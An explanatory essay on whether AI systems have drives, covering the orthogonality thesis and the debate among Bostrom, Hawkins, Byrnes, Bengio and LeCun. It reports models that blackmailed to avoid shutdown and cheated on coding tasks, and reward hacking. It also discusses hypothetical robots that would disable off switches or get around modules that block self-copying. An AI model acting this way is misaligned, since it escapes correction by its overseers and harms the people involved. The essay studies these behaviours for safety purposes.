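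Man and Damasio could answer that the laser hijacked a system whose function is to keep a body alive, and that a language model has no such system. But their own proposal implies that a robot could have real drives without any biology, which is a large part of the functionalists' position. The remaining dispute is over whether a drive has to protect something physical, or whether it could protect a number in a program, such as the energy level of an agent in a simulated world.

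Functionalists must decide how much of hunger's causal role is essential. A thermostat might have hunger under a loose definition, and perhaps only mammals do under a strict one. Williams discusses this difficulty for pleasant and unpleasant states in general. Even if functionalism is correct, whether today's models have drives is a question for experiments. So far, these have found internal states that push models towards certain actions, but no need that builds up, persists and then eases.

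### Why the behaviour matters even if it is not a drive

A model that blackmails someone does the same harm whether it is desperate to survive or only acting like a character who is. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that states such as desperation matter for safety whether or not the model is conscious, and proposes three tests for whether a model has such a state. Different measures of the state should agree, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model trained to have more of it should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation. The "desperate" vector does reasonably well on the second test, since it affected both blackmail and programming.

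Such a state can also be hard to detect from the model's output. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards "desperate" in the programming task, it cheated, but its writing was calm and methodical. They suggest that developers could monitor the vectors directly while a model is in use.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the shutdown and blackmail results to instrumental convergence, not to anything like an animal's survival drive. He concludes that developers should change the situation rather than try to restrain an inner urge. For instance, they could limit what an agent can do without supervision and make shutdown work without the agent's agreement.

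Chin also reports that Anthropic cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. He warns that the same underlying motive will reappear in other forms. This warning is hard to reconcile with his view that there is no inner urge. Some of his examples, such as helping a user commit fraud, also have little to do with self-protection.

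The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. If a model resists shutdown to finish its work, cancelling the task should help, and if it is playing a character, training it on better stories might help. Neither remedy would be enough for a model that needed to keep running in the way a mouse needs water.

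## Does the separation of drives from intelligence support the orthogonality thesis?

People who agree that intelligence is separate from drives still disagree about whether AI is dangerous. Zador and LeCun concluded from this separation that AI will not want to take over. Nick Bostrom concluded from a very similar separation that a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal, including one disastrous for people.

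### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in the same 2012 paper as instrumental convergence: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

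By intelligence, Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A search for good plans can serve any goal, so this kind of skill doesn't favour one goal over another. Decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, makes the separation explicit. An agent scores each action *a* by

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes that action, *U*(*o*) is how much the agent wants the outcome, and the sum covers every outcome. Suppose a red machine dispenses coffee 80 percent of the time and tea 20 percent, while a blue machine dispenses coffee 30 percent of the time and tea 70 percent. A robot that wants only coffee scores the machines 0.8 and 0.3 and uses the red one. A robot that wants only tea scores them 0.2 and 0.7 and uses the blue one. The robots know exactly the same things. To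 turn one into the other, an engineer would change *U* and leave *P* alone.

The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Knowing that a pan is hot makes people pull their hands away only because they also want to avoid being burned. If Hume is wrong, intelligence might determine goals indirectly, because a very intelligent agent would discover what is truly good and this belief would make it act well. If Hume is right, the same discovery would not motivate an agent that only wants to count grains of sand.

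But Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might also be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The thesis is about which agents could exist, so it would still be true if every superintelligence people built turned out to be kind. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. Some writers defend a stronger version, in which anyone able to build human-level AI could build it with any goal. The claim that matters most for safety is a separate one, about which goals the systems people actually build are likely to have.

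*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who worry about AI for defending the claim that a hostile superintelligence could exist, which is hard to deny, and then arguing as if they had shown that one is probable. The criticism is fair against anyone who cites the orthogonality thesis alone as a reason to expect disaster. But Bostrom's own case also relies on instrumental convergence and on the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal.

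Optimists can make the same kind of mistake in the other direction. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes LeCun as calling it "preposterous" that intelligent systems will inevitably want to dominate people, and as saying that someone would have to design them specifically to do so. The orthogonality thesis supports the claim that domination is not inevitable, but not the much stronger claim that only deliberate design could produce such a goal.

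Bostrom expected simple goals, such as maximising the number of paperclips, to be easier to create than human-like values. Language models make this look doubtful, since pretraining on human text produces systems that act out human-like values before anyone has given them a simple goal. Elsewhere in the paper he allows for something like this when he suggests that an AI copied directly from a human brain might inherit the person's motives, though a language model is a much looser copy, made from the writing of many people.

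### Why the same premise leads to opposite conclusions

Like Zador and LeCun, Bostrom argues from evolution. He writes that even a space alien would probably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury, its offspring or its reputation, whereas an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". The missing motives include the urge to dominate, which is why Zador and LeCun find this reassuring, but they also include loyalty, guilt and parental love.

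Byrnes makes a similar point about compassion. He notes that high-functioning sociopaths can plan and reason well but seem to have very different social instincts from everyone else. He concludes that a machine could run brain-like algorithms without any compassion, and that such a machine would be easier to build than a compassionate one because social instincts are hard to write as code.

Each conclusion needs an extra assumption:

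| | Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins | A copy of the cortex alone will want nothing | Learning does not create wants |
| Zador and LeCun | AI will serve the goals people set | People can get the goals they intend into a machine |
| Bostrom | A superintelligence may well have goals that are terrible for people | Good goals are hard to install |
| Byrnes | Brain-like AI will lack compassion by default | Compassion depends on particular inherited circuits |

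### Hawkins's machine that wants nothing

Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta, a company that applies ideas from neuroscience to AI. His 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, has a chapter on the existential risks of machine intelligence. He thinks AI could do a lot of harm in the wrong hands, but that it will not turn on humanity by itself.

Hawkins bases his argument on his view of the neocortex, which he describes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* episode, also from 2021, as about 150,000 small columns. He says each column uses much the same method to learn its own models of things such as a coffee cup, and the columns vote on what the person is looking at. For Hawkins, intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and learning a model does not make the learner care what happens. He compares the model to a map, which people can use to solve problems but which has no intentions.

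Fridman suggested that a machine might learn to think of itself as mortal, because a sense of urgency would help it achieve its goals. Hawkins replied that nobody learns to want to live, because the wish is built into our DNA. Hawkins's claim is harder to defend if, as Turner argues, the genome cannot specify a fear of death itself.

Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was relying on his understanding of the mechanism he was building, rather than on intuition. He compared himself to a computer designer, who knows that no program can add a register (a tiny memory slot in the processor) to the machine it runs on. But a learned goal would be more like software than a register, and Hawkins himself says that a computer's designer can't predict what people will run on it, including viruses.

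Hawkins, too, accepts that intelligence is of no use until something directs it. He says that a working machine also needs some kind of body, physical or virtual, as well as goals and safeguards, and that people will have to supply them. For example, the makers of a very smart car would need to tell it what matters in driving. He doesn't think the car would grow tired of driving and decide to do something else.

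Harris (2021), in *The Future of Intelligence*, questioned Hawkins about AI risk on another podcast. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a summary of their exchange, Harris argued that with something so complex, there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger. Hawkins agreed that there was a risk, but not an existential one, because machines would have only the parts of the brain that we gave them. He said we would leave out the old brain's hunger and fear of death because we would have no use for a machine that had them.

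Self-replication does scare Hawkins. He points out that a virus could wipe out humanity without any intelligence, and that nothing evolves unless it copies itself. He advises people never to build a machine that can copy itself, and doubts that anyone in the next hundred years will build a factory that makes more factories. Software is different, because copying a program takes seconds.

### Byrnes's reply

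Byrnes thinks Hawkins is right to separate goals from intelligence, and his own learning and steering subsystems are a more careful version of Hawkins's new and old brain. But Hawkins wants machines that can do things like build a settlement on Mars, and he writes that nobody would be happy to find the robots lying in the sun instead of working. The robots therefore need some motivation, and Byrnes thinks choosing it safely is the hard part.

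Hawkins imagines a conversation inside a hungry person's head. The neocortex calmly reports food along the river and more across a field where tigers live, and the old brain vetoes the field. Byrnes calls the part of a machine that does the old brain's job the Judge. If the Judge understood the world well enough to recognise a good Mars settlement, it would itself be an intelligent machine with the same need for motivation. Byrnes therefore expects engineers to write a fairly simple Judge. Like the brain's reward circuits, it would have to learn the value of things it doesn't understand, such as a lubricant for a gear in the settlement's oxygen machine.

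Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong:

- **The Judge rewards the wrong thing.** A company might install an AI chief executive whose Judge scores only the share price. It makes good business decisions for a year or two while secretly working out how to hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity.
- **The machine comes to value something the Judge would reject.** Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Hawkins thinks that people should do this. A machine built on the same plan might do it to the motives its designers gave it.

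Hawkins also argues that a machine's goal could become a threat only if the machine accepted our first request and ignored all later ones, and he can't see why anyone would design it that way. Byrnes replies that a machine could ignore later requests without being designed to. If Russell's coffee robot saw its owner coming to ask for tea instead, its Judge would still score plans by whether the coffee arrived, so turning off the microphone would score well.

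Safeguards have a similar weakness. Engineers could add a simple module that stops the robot from copying its own code, and Byrnes thinks they should. But a clever robot that wanted to copy itself would look for a way around the module, unless it also wanted the module to work.

One reader suggested to Byrnes that the Judge could be a neural network trained to recognise good plans, which would not need motives of its own. Byrnes was open to this but did not know what examples to train it on. Developers now do something similar when they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. Models can exploit flaws in the second model's scores, a problem known as reward hacking.

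Byrnes came to doubt that a cortex with no motives would be the perfect tool, partly because he thinks reward also guides thinking. He had once been keen on the idea, which another reader raised when asking why the machine needs a Judge. Someone working on a hard problem learns from what has worked before which ideas to pursue and when to give up on them. The case of the patient with akinetic mutism, who could follow conversations but reported an empty mind, fits this view. So does AI developers' recent heavy reliance on reinforcement learning to make language models better at long problems.

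Byrnes has the stronger argument. Hawkins may be right that a pure model of the world would not develop goals by itself, but he accepts that people will add them, so his optimism depends on how well they do it.

### What brains can show

Brains provide some evidence for the orthogonality thesis. A mouse uses the same knowledge of its cage to find food when it is hungry and water when it is thirsty, and researchers can use a laser to switch it from seeking one to seeking the other. This is close to changing *U* without changing *P*.

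But the mouse has only a short list of possible goals, all of which helped its ancestors survive. If Turner is right, evolution could attach a drive to salt but not to paperclips. Engineers don't have to work through a genome, so they need not face that limit, but they may face others. Byrnes thinks a machine probably needs curiosity to become generally intelligent, because the real world offers too few rewards to learn from otherwise. An intelligent system that wanted only to count grains of sand might study physics because it helps with counting, but a system that had learned nothing yet could not know that physics would help. Some goals may therefore be compatible with being intelligent but make it harder to become intelligent.

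Evidence from brains is an even poorer guide to whether trained networks keep their goals separate from their knowledge. Byrnes points out that engineers can usually divide machine-learning code into a part that learns and a part that supplies the reward. In AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, the reward comes from a small piece of code that checks for checkmate. If someone reversed the reward before training, the same algorithm would learn to lose. But after training, the network's knowledge of chess is mostly knowledge of how to win, and it has no separate list of goals that an engineer could edit.

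Goals and abilities seem to be at least as entangled in language models as in brains. Training one model to write insecure code also made it express wishes to harm people, which would be surprising if its goals were separate from its coding habits. This is a bigger problem for Zador and LeCun than for Bostrom. Their argument requires engineers to be able to set a machine's goals reliably, whereas his thesis requires only that agents with each combination of goal and intelligence could exist. That could be true even if no brain kept its drives separate from its intelligence.

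Some people doubt that the separation holds even in brains. Byrnes has written that the neocortex can work out whether a person is popular but doesn't supply the desire to be popular, which comes from an older part of the brain that is too simple to work out whether the person is popular. He treats this as a puzzle about how the two parts communicate. One commenter thought it might instead be a reason to reject the idea that separate modules handle thinking and motivation.

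### Would an intelligent agent outgrow a bad goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that warnings about superintelligence rely on two meanings of "intelligence". The first premise of the usual argument is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. This seems to refer to *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. This refers to *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

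Müller and Cannon then give "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Even someone brought up to count sand could come to see it as pointless, and a mind much more intelligent than ours should be able to do the same. If the meaning is instrumental intelligence, they doubt that people would lose control of AI. A chess program can beat any human but has no information about the world beyond the board, so it is hard to see how it could threaten anyone.

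The point about chess was more persuasive in 2021. AI agents now write software and use the internet, and one attacked real people during a security test in July 2026, so a system no longer needs human-like wisdom about its goals to act outside a narrow domain like chess.

The point about reflection is stronger. Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the original argument. The most natural reply is that an agent thinking about changing its goal has to judge the change by some standard. If it values only counting sand, it will notice that a future self who preferred poetry would count less. Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals for this reason, with some exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or it might already have a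 goal about what kind of agent to become.

Unlike the sand-counter, people have many goals, and Müller and Cannon point out that we often reflect when those goals conflict. Language models have a mixture of human-like dispositions, so they are probably more like people in this respect. Reflection could well change what the models pursue, but not necessarily for the better.

Some moral realists, who believe there are objective facts about right and wrong, expect greater intelligence to improve an agent's goals. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. If his preference is a mistake, we might expect a sufficiently intelligent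 agent to notice it, and to notice moral mistakes too.

The post's author puts the chance that moral realism is true at about 85 percent. The author also argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, including human extinction, so we may as well assume it is true. Giving this wager a 50 percent chance of working leaves a 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent chance that both realism and the wager fail. But the wager is about what we should worry about, so it can't make a machine behave any better if there are no moral facts for the machine to discover.

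Bostrom discussed the same character in 2012 and argued that the man might be irrational without being unintelligent, since he could plan brilliantly around his odd preference. Even if moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever ability it takes to fully understand them.

This reply works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. A moral realist could accept the reply and still expect planning and moral insight to develop together in practice. Experiments on language models do not support this expectation, since models that can explain why blackmail is wrong have still used it in tests.

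### Bengio's AI without goals

Under Bostrom's thesis, an intelligent agent can have almost any final goal. Yoshua Bengio wants to separate intelligence from goals more completely, and hopes to build a system with no final goal. He founded the research organisation LawZero to work on this, and told Fortune (2026) that he is now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals.

Hawkins expects a machine to want nothing unless someone gives it drives, but Bengio thinks ordinary training already gives it some. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining plausibly passes on human drives, and that reinforcement learning then rewards a model for its effect on the people who grade it. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated drives could explain misbehaviour that doesn't serve the user's goal, such as breaking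 rules to protect another AI.

Bengio calls his alternative Scientist AI. At its centre is a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true. Building and using it would take four steps:

1. **Label the evidence.** Software turns a web page claiming that the Earth is flat into a record that a particular person made this claim on a particular date. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts.
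2. **Train the Predictor to explain the evidence.** If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they have a false belief. The Predictor learns about people's goals in the same way, as facts about those people.
3. **Never reward consequences.** Training depends only on a fixed set of data. The Predictor never gets a better score because one of its answers changed something in the world.
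4. **Check for harm before acting.** Ordinary code asks the Predictor how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high. In one example from *AI Safety*, an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, and the system compares the predicted consequences with safety limits first.

The check compares the odds of harm when the system answers and when it stays silent. Suppose the probability of harm is 2 percent if it answers and 1 percent if it stays silent. The odds are then 0.02/0.98 and 0.01/0.99, and their natural logarithms differ by about 0.7. The system would withhold the answer if the threshold were 0.5 and release it if the threshold were 1.

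Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that would cause serious harm despite this check. Intuitively, such a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training never rewards that. As a rough illustration, suppose a disaster required 20 wrong answers, and each independently had a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong in the necessary way. The chance of all 20 going wrong would be 1 in 10²⁰.

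Real errors may not be independent, so the guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with. Bengio and colleagues support this assumption with arguments rather than experiments. They also specify what the labelling software must do but don't provide a finished design. Their guarantee covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

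The most obvious objection is that people want AI that does things. In April 2026, Bengio told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he could have explained this part of the idea better. He had emphasised a predictor that has no more preferences about the world than a weather model has about the weather. He now also wants to build agents from this predictor, by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely and then choosing accordingly.

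That puts a goal back into the system, and although people can read the goal, pursuing it could still go wrong. In Russell's coffee robot example, an honest Predictor might correctly report that disabling the off switch makes the coffee more likely to arrive, and only the check for harm would then stop the robot from disabling it. The Predictor's honesty should help with that check, since the Predictor would have no goal that hiding the danger could serve, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm.

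LawZero has not yet shown that the method works at scale. Wiblin reports that it has raised about $35 million, while a system to rival the leading models would cost billions. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones. It also plans to retrain existing open models, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Critics think the approach may be less sound in practice than in theory, or may arrive too late to matter.

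### LeCun's objection

Bengio argued for AI without goals at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. LeCun rejected the premise in a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), writing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text. He instead recommended systems that can only pursue the goals we give them, within guardrails they cannot break.

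Part of this dispute is about the word "objective". Bengio's Predictor has a training objective, which is to match the probabilities that the evidence supports, but it is meant to have no preference about what happens after it answers. Weather forecasts show that a system can be useful without such a preference. LeCun is right that a system that acts needs some way to choose between actions, and Bengio accepts this in the plan for agents he described to Wiblin two months later.

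LeCun's explanation of why language models are unsafe is hard to reconcile with the essay he wrote with Zador in 2019, because a model that emulates people could acquire something like a survival instinct without having evolved. LeCun could reply that the essay's argument still holds for the goal-driven machines he wants to build, which would not work by imitating people.

Bengio and LeCun now agree that imitation is a danger, and both want goals and guardrails that people can specify. LeCun would build the goals into the AI's design, so that everything it does is an attempt to fulfil them, while Bengio would keep the goals out of the trained network and put them in ordinary code that people can inspect. In either case, engineers would have to create the separation between goals and knowledge that Hawkins expects to get simply by leaving out the old brain.
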